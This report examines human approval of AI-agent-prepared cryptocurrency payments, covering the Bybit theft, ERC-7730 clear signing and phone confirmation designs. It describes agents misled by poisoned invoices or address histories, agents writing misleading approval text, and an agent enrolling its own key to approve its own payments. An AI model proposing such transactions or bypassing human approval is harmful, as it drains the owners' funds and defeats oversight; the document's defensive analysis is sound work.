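Other companies are also working on approvals for agents. The Block reports that MetaMask, a software wallet, is adding agent features that need a person's approval before anything executes. Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) describes how Token, a hardware maker like Yubico, released software in June 2026 for approving agent actions and later released a smart card with a fingerprint reader. The fingerprint is better evidence of who approved an action than a press on a Ledger.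 But the card signs with FIDO2, so an ordinary signature from it, like one from a YubiKey, doesn't show that the person saw the stranger's address.

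## The Bybit theft and approval of unreadable data

On February 21, 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what they thought was a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. They signed with Ledger devices, and the keys never left them. But the transaction gave thieves control of the sending wallet, and they stole about $1.5 billion from it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers whom the bureau calls TraderTraitor and others call the Lazarus Group.

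In the Bybit theft, the executives relied on the web page that prepared the transaction to know what they were approving. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that both prepares a payment and describes it puts its owner in much the same position.

### A wallet that needs three signatures

Bybit kept the funds in a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that pays out only after a minimum number of approved keys have signed. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, describes this as an n-of-m rule, where n is the number of signatures required and m is the number of signers. Bybit required three signatures, so one stolen key or one dishonest executive could not move the money alone.

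The software was Safe{Wallet}, a free product from the company Safe. It combines a contract on the blockchain with a website. One signer proposes and signs a transaction on the website, where the other signers can then see it. Bybit used the website every two or three weeks to refill the wallet that pays customers' withdrawals, according to CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site that covered a livestream by Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

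The address that holds the money in a Safe wallet contains very little code. Its first storage slot holds the address of a second contract, which contains all the rules, including the one that requires three signatures. Anyone who can overwrite that slot can replace all the rules.

### From Safe's servers to an empty wallet

The thieves started with a developer at Safe who had downloaded a suspicious software project named after a stock-investment simulator, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. They took session tokens from the developer's laptop. These are temporary credentials that a cloud service issues after login, and they let the thieves bypass multi-factor authentication, Safe said in an update quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

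Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution* gives a timeline of the theft. The thieves entered Safe's cloud account on February 5 and explored it for 12 days. On February 19, at 15:29 UTC, they replaced a JavaScript file on Safe's website, part of the code that runs in each visitor's browser. On February 21, at 14:13:35, Ethereum executed the transaction that the executives had signed. The website had a clean file again by 14:15:13. The ether left the wallet at 14:16:11, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Half an hour later, Zhou, who had signed last, heard about the theft from his chief financial officer.

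By CertiK's count, the attackers stole about 401,000 ether and 113,000 tokens representing ether lent out or locked up to earn a return, worth $1.46 billion in total. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. According to CriptoNoticias, the executives had meant to move about 13,000 ether. Bybit covered the loss with loans and its own reserves, and kept paying withdrawals. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) reports that Binance, another exchange, has since given a preliminary estimate of $6.3 billion in losses from an attack in October 2026. Binance had found no evidence of leaked keys in that case either.

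Sygnia and Verichains, the forensic companies that Bybit hired, contradicted some early commentary, such as Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which assumed that malware had infected the signers' computers. According to Sygnia's interim report, quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the altered file came from Safe's cloud storage, and every computer used for the signing had a copy. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Bybit (2025) then announced that it "is and remains 100% secure", although three of its executives had approved the transaction that carried out the theft. The findings support only the narrower claim that nobody had broken into Bybit's computers.

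### How the page swapped the transaction

The altered file was public for two days, so outsiders could study it. Rivas and two colleagues at the security company NCC Group explain how it worked in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025):

1. The script checked which wallet the visitor was using. It acted only on Bybit's cold wallet and one other, which Sygnia thought probably belonged to the thieves. All other customers got the normal website.
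2. When an executive clicked to sign, the script saved a copy of the intended transfer and put different values in several of its fields.
3. The browser sent the altered transaction to the executive's device, which signed it.
4. The script put the original values back and sent them to Safe's server together with the new signature.
5. The next executive opened the website and saw the intended transfer. The script made the same substitution again, so all three signatures covered the same altered transaction.
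6. The thieves collected the signatures, which Safe's service makes public, and submitted the transaction themselves. The contract accepts a signed transaction from anyone.

The fourth step should have failed, because the signature did not match the data that came with it. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server did not check this at the time, and found that Safe added a check afterwards. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) confirms that a compromised developer machine led to a disguised transaction, and reports that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the contracts or in the source code of the website and services. This finding is hard to reconcile with the missing check, unless Safe doesn't count the missing check as a vulnerability.

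### Why a "transfer" replaced the wallet's rules

The main differences between the two transactions fit in a small table.

| Field | Routine refill | What the executives signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract written by the thieves |
| Amount of ether | The sum to move | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to "transfer" with an address and the number 0 |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

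The attack worked because the transaction's operation field was set to delegatecall. In a delegatecall, the wallet runs another contract's code as if it were its own, so that code can overwrite the wallet's storage, whereas a contract that receives an ordinary call can change only its own.

The thieves had published two contracts three days earlier. The first had a function named "transfer" that took an address and a number, as a token's transfer function does. Instead of moving tokens, it wrote the address into the first storage slot of whichever contract was running it. When Bybit's wallet ran this function by delegatecall, the function replaced the address of the wallet's rules in that slot with the address of the thieves' second contract. The second contract had functions for emptying the wallet and did not require three signatures.

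The thieves took everything in the wallet by changing the wallet's rules. If they had changed only the recipient of a routine refill, Bybit would have lost just the amount of that refill.

The data was disguised as a token transfer. Its first four bytes were the same as in the firm's 500 USDC payment to its supplier, because those bytes depend only on a function's name and the types of its inputs. Anyone can publish a contract with a "transfer" function that does something else. Software that decodes only the data field would report a transfer of zero tokens, which looks odd but harmless.

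### What the signers saw on their devices

The executives' computers showed the correct address and amount on Safe's genuine website. The altered transaction reached their Ledgers, but accounts differ on how closely Zhou checked it there. CriptoNoticias reports him as saying in a livestream that his Ledger showed a block of code with no clear destination, and that he checked it, but not completely. According to CertiK's summary of the same livestream, he didn't verify the data on the device at all. The accounts include little about what the other two executives did.

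Rivas and colleagues show what a different device, a Trezor Model T, would have displayed. Safe transactions use a message format called EIP-712, which lets a device list the fields by name. On the Trezor, a signer could have noticed the unfamiliar destination and the 1 in the operation field. The data field would still have been a long string of characters, because the format does not mark this field as containing another instruction. A device that doesn't support the format shows even less, and its owner has to sign blind.

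Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* calls Zhou's incomplete check "the linchpin of the successful exploit". That seems a bit harsh, because he could have read every character on the Ledger without knowing what the correct ones were. A listed operation field would not have been enough to identify the theft either, because Bybit had used a legitimate delegatecall to move tokens on January 14. Of the items that Qin and Duan asked wallet users about, function names were among the hardest to understand. The function name in this transaction was familiar, which probably made things worse.

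Bybit had good answers to two of the five questions, because the devices held the keys and nobody could press the buttons remotely. The approval failed on two others, what the signatures covered and who drew the screen. The signatures covered data that none of the executives could read. Each Ledger had its own trusted display, but the only readable description was on a web page that the thieves controlled. The record was also weak. The blockchain showed three valid signatures, but investigators had to search browser caches and web archives to find out what the signers had seen.

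### Three signers and one web page

Additional signers help when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each signer would overlook a bad transaction 40% of the time. If three check it separately, all three overlook it in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. But if they all read the same false page, whatever deceives the first will almost certainly deceive the others, so all three overlook it in close to 40% of cases. The last signer may also look less closely because two colleagues have already approved.

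Ten signers would not have stopped the theft any more than three did if all ten had relied on Safe's website. One signer with a separate source of information could have stopped it by refusing to sign, if the thieves couldn't use someone else's signature instead. Syed and colleagues therefore require an honest, independent check in every group of signers large enough to release funds. In an n-of-m wallet, at least m − n + 1 signers must check independently. If a wallet requires three of six signatures, for example, four signers must check, because if only three did, the other three could approve a payment without them.

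Signers who use separate computers are not independent if one attacker controls those computers, as happened in the October 2024 theft of about $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital. According to CertiK, the thieves posed as a former contractor on Telegram, sent a file containing malware, and gained control of several developers' computers. The developers used Ledger and Trezor devices. The Block reports that their laptops showed a normal Safe page while the devices signed a transaction that handed over ownership of Radiant's contracts.

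The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million in July 2024, also from a multi-signature wallet. WazirX said the interface of Liminal, its custody provider, had displayed something other than what WazirX's staff signed. Liminal denied a breach of its platform and blamed WazirX's computers. The case resembles Bybit if WazirX is right and Radiant if Liminal is. Trail of Bits classifies all three thefts as compromises of the computers used to manage the wallet, which leaves open whose computers were compromised in the WazirX case.

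### Recomputing the digest on another machine

*Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) counts insufficient independent verification before approval among Bybit's weaknesses. The most direct way to add it is to calculate the digest a second time. For an EIP-712 message the formula is

digest = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domain hash ‖ message hash)

where keccak256 is Ethereum's hash function and ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end. For a Safe wallet, the domain hash covers the network and the wallet's address, and the message hash covers the fields in the table above plus a few others, such as the sequence number. A signer enters the intended transfer on a separate computer, calculates the digest, and compares it with the one on the device. If the device shows the two component hashes instead, the signer can compare those.

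At Bybit the two digests would not have matched, even if the signer had copied the transfer from Safe's server, because the server had stored the original version. A more careful thief could store the altered version there and change only what the web page displays, and the digests would then match. The check would still help if the second computer listed the fields in readable form, but whoever read them would have to know what a delegatecall is.

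The signer also has to compare all 64 characters of the digest. As with an Ethereum address, a thief can match the first four and last four characters, in this case by varying an unimportant field such as a fee setting. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. People can miss a changed digit even in a bank account number, which is shorter, so it makes sense to automate the comparison.

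Syed and colleagues propose a design in which the customer confirms the payment through a separate service. Independent signers then decode the exact transaction, compare it with what the customer confirmed, and calculate the digest themselves. The test program rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 good ones. But the requests were synthetic, and the program does not decode real blockchain transactions, the step that failed at Bybit. When the researchers compromised the service that confirms payments, the bad requests got through, and only a spending limit contained the loss.

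### Simulation, delays and simpler wallets

A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows what would change. For Bybit, it would have shown that no ether moved and that the wallet's first storage slot changed, which is not what a refill does. But CertiK reports that in the Radiant case, simulations with a tool called Tenderly revealed nothing. Presumably the signers simulated the transaction that their laptops displayed, not the one sent to their devices. A simulation is useful only if it uses the data that the device will sign and runs on a computer the attacker doesn't control.

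Another option is a time-lock, which makes a contract wait before it carries out an approved change. The thieves emptied Bybit's wallet 2 minutes and 36 seconds after they took control of it, so a delay of even one day would have made a large difference. But the delay would have had to cover every delegatecall. One limited to recognized upgrade functions would have missed this transaction, which called none of them. Somebody also has to read the pending transaction during the delay and be able to cancel it. An exchange that refills a wallet every two or three weeks can probably wait a day, but a firm with an overdue invoice may not want to.

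Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only send ether and tokens. This looks like the best of the remedies for Bybit's purpose because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem. The wallet's contract would have rejected the delegatecall even with three valid signatures. Bybit would have given up little, since it could have used an ordinary call to move the tokens it transferred by delegatecall in January.

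Such a wallet doesn't prevent every theft. The same script could have changed an ordinary transfer to send everything in the wallet to the thieves' address. But a device can show an ordinary transfer in readable form, and the contract can refuse any recipient that is not on a preset list. Changes to that list then need their own protection, as with Circle's recipient list. Syed and colleagues keep such administrative changes on a separate path that the payment system can't use.

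### When an agent prepares the data

Suppose the firm keeps its USDC in a Safe wallet with three signers, and its agent proposes the 500 USDC payment. A legitimate proposal has the USDC contract as its destination, operation 0, and a data field that calls "transfer" with the supplier's address and the number 500,000,000. A proposal modeled on the Bybit theft would have an attacker's contract as its destination, operation 1, and a data field that also calls "transfer". If all three signers approve it, the firm loses its entire balance instead of 500 USDC.

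The thieves spent two weeks inside Safe's cloud account to get between the signers and their devices. A firm that uses an agent puts it in that position from the start, so an attacker may only need to plant text in an invoice. For this trick to work, though, the agent would have to copy the attacker's values exactly.

Unlike Bybit, the firm can still rely on Safe's website if the attacker controls only the agent. A signer who opens the site on another computer sees the proposal as the agent submitted it, including the strange destination and the delegatecall. This check works only if the signers read the website rather than the agent's summary in a chat window. Three people who read the same summary are no more independent than the three executives were, and a second agent that reads the same poisoned invoice may make the same mistake as the first.

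Agents may also make unusual transactions look normal. Bybit's refills were all similar, so a delegatecall should have stood out. An agent that swaps currencies, grants allowances and pays ten suppliers at once will send its owners requests involving unfamiliar contracts every week. Safe's own method for combining several payments uses a delegatecall, so the firm could not treat every delegatecall, shown as a 1 in the operation field, as an attack. Clear-signing descriptors can make more of these requests readable. For paying suppliers, it is easier to give the agent a wallet that can only send tokens to listed addresses, and to have someone other than the agent prepare any change to the list.

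## ERC-7730 and readable transactions on the device

A hardware wallet can decode an Ethereum transaction correctly and still have nothing useful to show, because the data contains a function code and some numbers but no explanation of what the function does or what the numbers represent. ERC-7730, a draft Ethereum standard that began at Ledger in 2024, defines a file format for providing that explanation.

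### What the data field contains

The firm's payment of 500 USDC to the stranger has a data field of 68 bytes, written here as pairs of characters:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | a9059cbb | The code for a function named "transfer" |
| 5 to 36 | 24 zeros, then the 40 characters of the stranger's address | The recipient |
| 37 to 68 | 56 zeros, then 1dcd6500 | The number 500,000,000 |

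The function code is the start of a hash of the text "transfer(address,uint256)" (uint256 is a large whole number). The device can't work out the text from the code, so it needs a list of known functions. A function with a familiar name can still do something unexpected, as when the Bybit thieves wrote their own "transfer" function.

The device can show the number as 500 USDC only if it has the number of decimals USDC uses, which is six. If the token used 18, as many do, the same number would be a tiny fraction of one token, and if it used two, it would be 5 million tokens. The token's contract stores the number of decimals, but the transaction doesn't include it, and a hardware wallet has no connection of its own to the blockchain. Ledger warns that with the wrong number of decimals, its screen could show 10 USDT, another dollar token, when the owner is sending 1,000. The mistake is easy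 to make, and *ERC-7730* itself (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the token DAI has six decimals, although the real DAI has 18.

Other numbers are even harder to interpret, since the same 32 bytes could hold a date or a percentage. Developers usually publish an ABI, a list of a contract's functions and their input types, which is enough to split the data into fields. But Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* points out that an ABI doesn't show what a call is for, and that a malicious contract can come with a deceptive one. Ledger also considers simulation insufficient, because a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss.

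### A descriptor for the payment

ERC-7730 adds the missing information in a file called a descriptor. The descriptor below would cover the firm's payment. It omits the line identifying the format version and uses a placeholder for the contract address.

```json
{
  "context": {
    "contract": {
      "deployments": [
        { "address": "USDC-CONTRACT-ADDRESS", "chainId": 1 }
      ]
    }
  },
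  "metadata": { "contractName": "USDC", "owner": "Circle" },
  "display": {
    "formats": {
      "transfer(address recipient,uint256 amount)": {
        "intent": "Send",
        "fields": [
          { "label": "Amount", "path": "amount",
            "format": "tokenAmount",
            "params": { "tokenPath": "@.to" } },
          { "label": "To", "path": "recipient",
            "format": "addressName" }
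        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A wallet applies it as follows:

1. It checks that the transaction's network and destination match an entry under "deployments". Chain 1 is Ethereum's main network. A fake token at another address fails this check, whatever it calls itself.
2. It removes the words "recipient" and "amount" from the function line, hashes what is left, and compares the first four bytes with a9059cbb.
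3. It reads the two values from the data.
4. It looks up the token's symbol and decimals. "@.to" stands for the destination of the transaction, which is the USDC contract and not the person receiving the money. The wallet can now convert 500,000,000 into 500 USDC.
5. It replaces the recipient's address with a name if a trusted source supplies one. Otherwise it shows the address.

With a sample address from the standard in place of the stranger's, the screen would read:

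```
Send
Amount  500 USDC
To      0x5aAeb6053F3E94C9b9A09f33669435E7Ef1BeAed
```

The signature covers the transaction but not the words on the device's screen. If the ERC-7730 descriptor is wrong, the owner still produces a valid signature, and nobody can tell from the signature which descriptor the device used.

A Ledger device doesn't need a descriptor for this payment. Ledger maintains a database of tokens and signs each entry's symbol, contract address and decimals. According to the documentation for *Struct EthApp*, a third-party library, the signature also covers the network, and the host sends the entry to the device just before the transaction. The device checks the entry against a fixed public key, so a compromised host can't relabel a token or change its decimals.

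The host can leave the entry out, though. In an older Ledger software library, if a developer supplies no display information, the owner can still sign the transaction, but has to sign it blind. An attacker who can't forge a description may therefore send none. The owner is safe only if they treat missing text as a reason to refuse, and people who use new applications have often learned to sign anyway.

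### Who writes and reviews a descriptor

In 2021, Ledger first responded to more complex transactions by letting individual applications add decoding code to its devices. According to Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026), each plug-in took development work and knowledge of Ledger's hardware, so the approach didn't scale. Ledger replaced the plug-ins with a general parser that reads descriptions, then published the description format so that other wallets could use it.

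A contract's developers are best placed to write its descriptor because they know what its fields mean. They can do this without changing the contract, and anyone else can submit a descriptor too. *Implement ERC-7730*, on Clear Signing's website, describes the review process. Automated checks test the file against the format and the contract on the blockchain. Maintainers then review its labels before publishing it in a shared registry, and outside auditors may add their findings.

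None of this amounts to approval, and the website states that the registry may contain malicious entries "by design". Each wallet decides what to display. Sourcify collects the source code of contracts and helps develop the standard. Its *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes how a wallet can decide using a second proposal, ERC-8176, under which auditors sign statements that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract. A wallet chooses which auditors to trust and ignores descriptors without a signed statement from any of them. It should also check whether an auditor has withdrawn a statement. Cyfrin, a security company, has published the first round of these statements.

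Such a signature also protects the file on its way to the wallet, because any change to the file makes the signature invalid. But a small device may not be able to do these checks itself. Sourcify is still asking wallet makers whether their devices have room for a full descriptor and can verify the auditors' statements. If they can't, the manufacturer's servers have to do the checks, and the owner has to trust the manufacturer.

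### Missing, outdated and misleading descriptors

When a wallet finds no matching descriptor, Castillo and colleagues recommend that it show "Unknown function" and the raw values, and that it never borrow another contract's labels. This avoids misleading the owner, but they still can't read what they are signing.

The same happens when auditors withdraw their support, for example because thieves have taken over a contract. In the standard's public discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, one participant objects that the owner would then see the same screen as for a contract that nobody has described yet. Since people will be signing transactions with undescribed contracts blind for years, the participant wants the wallet to show a warning instead. This seems right, because removing the readable description doesn't tell the owner about a known theft.

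An outdated descriptor can be worse than a missing one. Many contracts let their owners replace the code while the address stays the same. If a new version changes what a function does but not its name or input types, the old descriptor still matches and the screen still shows the old meaning. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8176* thinks it unfair to expect auditors to watch every contract for such changes. They propose that descriptors specify whether the contract's meaning can change and where on the blockchain to look, so the wallet can check before it displays anything.

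A descriptor can also be wrong from the start. The format has an option to mark a field as never visible, which is useful for technical values that no one needs to read. If that option were used on the recipient, the firm's screen would show only "Send 500 USDC". The file would still be correctly formatted and match the right contract, so an automated check might well accept it. A person has to compare the descriptor with the contract to notice that the recipient is missing.

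### A neutral steward and patchy coverage

Until May 2026, the registry was on Ledger's GitHub account. On May 12, the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, took over the registry. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) calls the foundation a credibly neutral steward. Ledger, Trezor, MetaMask and other wallet makers belong to the working group. Anyone may host their own copy of the registry.

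Ledger had practical reasons to give up control of ERC-7730. It says the first version of the format was too closely tied to its own products for others to adopt easily. Rivals also have little reason to build on a registry that one manufacturer controls.

Even with the registry moved, a Ledger shows a transaction from another company's wallet software in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. So the firm could choose a contract with an excellent descriptor and still see unreadable data if it prepared the payment in software from a company without an agreement.

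Some developers think the project hasn't gone far enough. One critic in the EIP-7730 thread calls central registries "honeypots", because an attacker who compromises one could deceive many users at once. *ERC-8283*, a proposal to move the registry onto the blockchain, also warns that if wallets begin to block blind signing, the registry could become a list of contracts that people are allowed to use, with a queue to get on it.

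For now there is little danger of that. Bankless counted more than 40 protocols with published descriptors in May. An undated example in Ledger's *Command line usage* processes 294 files. Sourcify has the source code of over 28 million contracts, but comparing against that total makes coverage look worse than it is, because many of those contracts are copies or hardly used, and one descriptor can cover several addresses. The share of transactions that a wallet can explain would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have published it.

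Wallet support is also incomplete. Sourcify lists working implementations from Ledger, Trezor and the software wallet Ambire. WalletConnect, whose software links wallets to applications, has been urging other wallets to add support in 2026. In July, according to Ledger's reference page, Ledger's tools and the registry still used version 1, which the standard now lists as deprecated. A wallet must reject a descriptor whose main version it doesn't support, so some owners may see unreadable data even when a good descriptor exists.

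### Calls inside calls

Some functions take instructions for another contract as an input. Safe's multi-signature wallets work this way, and so do many services that combine an approval with a swap. A descriptor can mark this input as an embedded call. The wallet then looks up a second descriptor, for the inner contract, and uses it to show the embedded call too.

ERC-7730 would have removed the disguise in the Bybit theft if the devices had supported it. The inner call went to the thieves' own contract, so a descriptor for a real token would not have matched, even if the function name looked familiar. But a wallet is allowed to show only a hash of an inner call that has no matching descriptor, so the executives might have seen a clear description of the outer call and only a hash of the dangerous inner one.

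Device memory also limits how inner calls can be displayed. In the discussion thread, a Ledger representative expected the first version to show them one after another with a divider between them, rather than nested. That is fine for two calls. ERC-7730 also doesn't allow a descriptor to contain its own program, so that wallets can stay simple. Sourcify guesses that the format can handle perhaps 99% of cases.

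### Batches with unseen recipients

If the agent pays ten suppliers in one transaction, the device has to show ten amounts and ten addresses. ERC-7730 lets a wallet repeat the fields for every payment, or join short sentences about separate operations with "and". But one of its examples, for a function that sends tokens to a list of people, shows the first recipient and the total number of recipients. With that layout, an agent could list a supplier first and a stranger second, and the user wouldn't see the stranger's address. German banks' chipTAN readers had a similar weakness when they showed only the total of a collective transfer.

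Deciding what to show is sometimes difficult. One developer in the thread describes a contract that makes a list of payments, some with the signer's money and some with money already in the contract. Showing every amount would overstate what the signer pays, but showing only the first might hide most of it. The display should include only the payments made with the signer's money. The developer asks how to express that, but the format has no obvious way to do it because its display conditions test a field's own value, not the value of the field next to it.

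### Unlimited allowances

Applications that withdraw a user's tokens through an allowance often request the largest number that fits in the field, so they never have to request another. Displayed in full, that number would fill the screen with more than 70 digits. A descriptor can set a threshold above which the wallet displays "Unlimited USDC" instead.

The threshold doesn't depend on how much the owner has. In the standard's general example, it is half of the largest possible number. Suppose the firm has 20,000 USDC and the agent requests an allowance of 1 million for the stranger. The stranger could take all of the firm's USDC, but the screen would show the allowance as an ordinary amount. The bookkeeper therefore needs to compare the allowance with the invoice instead of looking for the word "unlimited".

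### Look-alike addresses and long text

Devices with small screens often shorten Ethereum addresses. The standard lets the device decide how, and its example keeps four characters at each end, as in 0x5aAe...eAed. An attacker can't match all 40 characters of an address, but matching these eight, ignoring capitalization, takes about 72 minutes at a million attempts a second. Matching eight characters of a digest takes the same number of attempts. Matching six characters at each end of an address would take nearly nine years at that speed, though attackers can use much faster hardware.

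The attacker also has to get the firm to use the look-alike address. One method, called address poisoning, is to create a worthless transaction that puts the address in the firm's payment history. An agent that looks up where it sent the last payment may then copy the wrong entry. If the device shortens addresses, even a bookkeeper who compares every visible character will see no difference from the supplier's address.

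Names are easier to compare, but someone has to maintain the list. If the list is stored on the host, a compromised host can save the stranger's address under the supplier's name. An online naming service can also return the wrong address. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend showing the full address along with the name, which is safer but means the user has to compare 40 characters again.

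Text that someone else controls can also do harm. In the standard's example, an attacker puts "to vitalik.eth" in a token's name, so a one-line summary appears to name a well-known recipient before the real one. A very long name can push the recipient off the screen. Showing each value under its own label makes the false recipient easier to spot. To keep a long name from hiding the real one, the device should require the owner to scroll through everything before it shows the approve button. Ledger advises authors to put the most important fields first for small displays, but a malicious author won't follow that advice.

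### The wrong coin on a genuine screen

In August 2020, a developer known as Monokh disclosed a flaw in Ledger's devices that a better descriptor would not have fixed. Ledger's Bitcoin app shared code with its apps for related coins such as Litecoin, and the device did not confine each app to the keys for its own coin. While the Litecoin app was open, malicious software on the host could send it a Bitcoin transaction, and the screen would show an amount in litecoin and an address in Litecoin's format. If the owner confirmed, the device produced a valid signature for a payment in bitcoin.

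The unit on the screen depended on which app was open, not on which key signed, so someone who meant to send 0.1 litecoin could send 0.1 bitcoin, which was worth far more. The number displayed was correct, and the host hadn't tampered with the screen. Ledger responded by adding a warning for requests that use unexpected keys.

Bitcoin and Litecoin transactions look almost the same and do not name their coin, so the device had to get the name from somewhere else. An Ethereum transaction normally includes its network's number, and the signature covers it. This prevents the same confusion between networks, but the text "500 USDC" still depends on a token entry that isn't part of the transaction. If that entry is wrong, even a trusted display can show the wrong text.

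### Where the supplier's address comes from

In the running example, a Ledger with the right token entry can show that the firm is about to send 500 USDC to the stranger's address, which is everything the transaction contains. Apart from the address, the screen would look the same if the payment were going to the supplier, because no token database or descriptor lists the firm's suppliers.

The bookkeeper still needs an independent copy of the address, such as the one in a printed contract. They could also get it by phoning the supplier, if the number doesn't come from the invoice. The firm could also send 1 USDC first and ask the supplier whether it arrived, but would then have to check that the larger payment goes to the same address.

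People easily miss a changed character, so it makes sense to compare the addresses once, slowly and with a second person, before adding the supplier to a recipient list that the agent can't edit.

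## Phones as approval devices

A phone can show a full Ethereum address, read a fingerprint and keep a key in secure hardware, and the firm's bookkeeper already carries one. If the agent runs on an office computer, it also can't directly access the phone, so it would be reasonable to send the phone a request like the one Auth0 sends in Yubico's design with IBM. But phones generally lack a trusted display. The secure hardware protects the key, but the screen is drawn by the operating system, which also runs the browser, the mail and every other app. Google once offered Android developers a way around this problem.

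### A prompt drawn outside Android

Android 9 introduced Android Protected Confirmation on phones whose makers chose to support it. It used the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the phone that runs small programs beyond Android's control. Google's *Protected Confirmation* describes the two programs involved. ConfirmationUI draws the prompt and issues a token when the user accepts. KeyMint manages keys and can create one that works only for text the user has confirmed this way.

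Suppose a payment service holds the firm's USDC and has an app on the bookkeeper's phone. Following the procedure in Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, the 500 USDC payment would go like this:

1. During setup, the app creates a key with the confirmation requirement. It sends the public half to the service with an attestation certificate, which shows that the requirement is in place.
2. The agent submits a payment of 500 USDC to the stranger's address. The service sends the app the details and a fresh nonce.
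3. The app requests a prompt with the text "Send 500 USDC to" and the full address.
4. ConfirmationUI takes over the screen and shows this text. The bookkeeper accepts by pressing a physical button twice, according to the wording in Google's *Accessibility* guidelines.
5. The app receives a record that contains the displayed text and the nonce, and has KeyMint sign it.
6. The service checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce. It then compares the text with the payment it is about to make.

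Malware that controlled Android could still request a prompt showing the supplier's address. But the signature would then cover that address, and the service would detect that the text didn't match the payment to the stranger. Google designed the feature to stay secure even if an attacker had taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system.

This depends on the last step, which a developer could easily get wrong. The signed record has a second field for extra data, which the user never sees. If the service read the recipient from that field, it could pay the stranger even though the bookkeeper had approved a payment to the supplier. Google warns developers about this, and its *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the service generate the expected text with the same code as the phone and compare it with the text in the signed record.

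The rules for phone makers in Google's *Considerations* would have prevented several of the tricks used against other devices. They required that no component under the kernel's control be able to drive the confirmation button's wire. The prompt had to ignore all input for the first second, so that someone busy with another app would not accept it by accident. If the text didn't fit on the screen, the phone had to cancel the request, so a long name could not push the recipient out of view. Notifications could not cover the prompt, and screen-sharing software could not show or answer it.

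### Why Google abandoned it

Google gave its reasons for retiring Android Protected Confirmation in a note to a code change, *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*. Each phone maker had to write and maintain a lot of display code inside the TEE for its own hardware, and there was no common version. Few app developers adopted the feature, because Android had other ways to confirm what a user wanted, such as keys that require a fingerprint. Google acknowledged that these are less secure than a trusted screen but more widespread. It planned to retire the feature while looking for an alternative that phone makers could support.

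The feature's official status is confusing. A later change, mirrored by OmniROM as *Revert "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation"*, removed the deprecation marks from the code and called them an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's reference page for developers, updated in February 2026, has no deprecation warning, and the table of contents of Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) still lists the feature. But Breckenridge and colleagues treat it as deprecated and urge mobile operating system vendors to offer a confirmation screen drawn by the TEE. A payment service that started building on Protected Confirmation now would be taking a considerable risk.

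The history resembles that of WebAuthn's text extensions, which browsers never implemented. Both designs were sound but needed work from companies that saw little demand for them. Agents may increase the demand, since their owners now have many kinds of action to approve besides bank transfers.

### What ordinary approval apps leave to the operating system

In a typical approval app, secure hardware holds the key and can require a fingerprint or face scan before it signs. But the hardware receives only confirmation that the scan matched, and no information about what was on the screen. The app and the operating system are responsible for linking the scan to the payment.

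Many apps don't make that link in a way that outsiders can verify. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo Mobile, which lets any service ask a person to approve an action. The app signs an identifier that Duo chooses, and Duo tells the service "allow" or "deny". If the payment to the stranger went through, the service would have only Duo's word that the bookkeeper approved it, and no proof to show an auditor.

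Enrollment is the larger problem when an agent is involved. Someone activates the app with a code shown on the computer. An agent that reads this code can register its own key and approve its own payments, and unofficial programs that enroll in place of the real app already exist. Duo can also fall back on text messages, phone calls and passcodes. These choices are reasonable for logins, because a lost phone shouldn't lock an employee out for a week, but they give the agent more ways to get an approval without the employee. A company that disables the fallbacks, requires a fingerprint and trusts Duo to verify its apps would be much safer.

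World issues digital credentials showing that the holder is a unique human. Its software package for approving agent actions has a different flaw. The agent writes the description that appears in World's app, and the resulting proof doesn't cover that description. The published version also doesn't check that the proof belongs to the action the agent requested. So a person could read "pay the supplier" on their own phone and, by approving it, authorize the payment to the stranger.

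Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by not letting the agent write the description. Their gateway, on a separate machine, writes it from the actual tool call, and a passkey on the user's phone signs a digest of that call. In one test, the call would email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an attacker. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the call when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's. As with a YubiKey, though, the person has to rely on the web page that shows the description. Kodathala and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the phone.

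### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, an open-source prototype from October 2026, to find out how much an ordinary phone can prove. For the firm's payment, it would work as follows:

1. The service sends the app a challenge. The app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and returns the public half, with evidence about the app and the key.
2. The service checks this evidence against certificates from Google or Apple and stores the public key.
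3. The agent submits the payment. The service sends the app a request that states the amount and the stranger's full address.
4. The app shows the request. On Android it also checks that its window is in front and that nothing covers it.
5. The bookkeeper approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the key signs exactly the text on the screen.
6. The service verifies the signature and makes that payment and no other.

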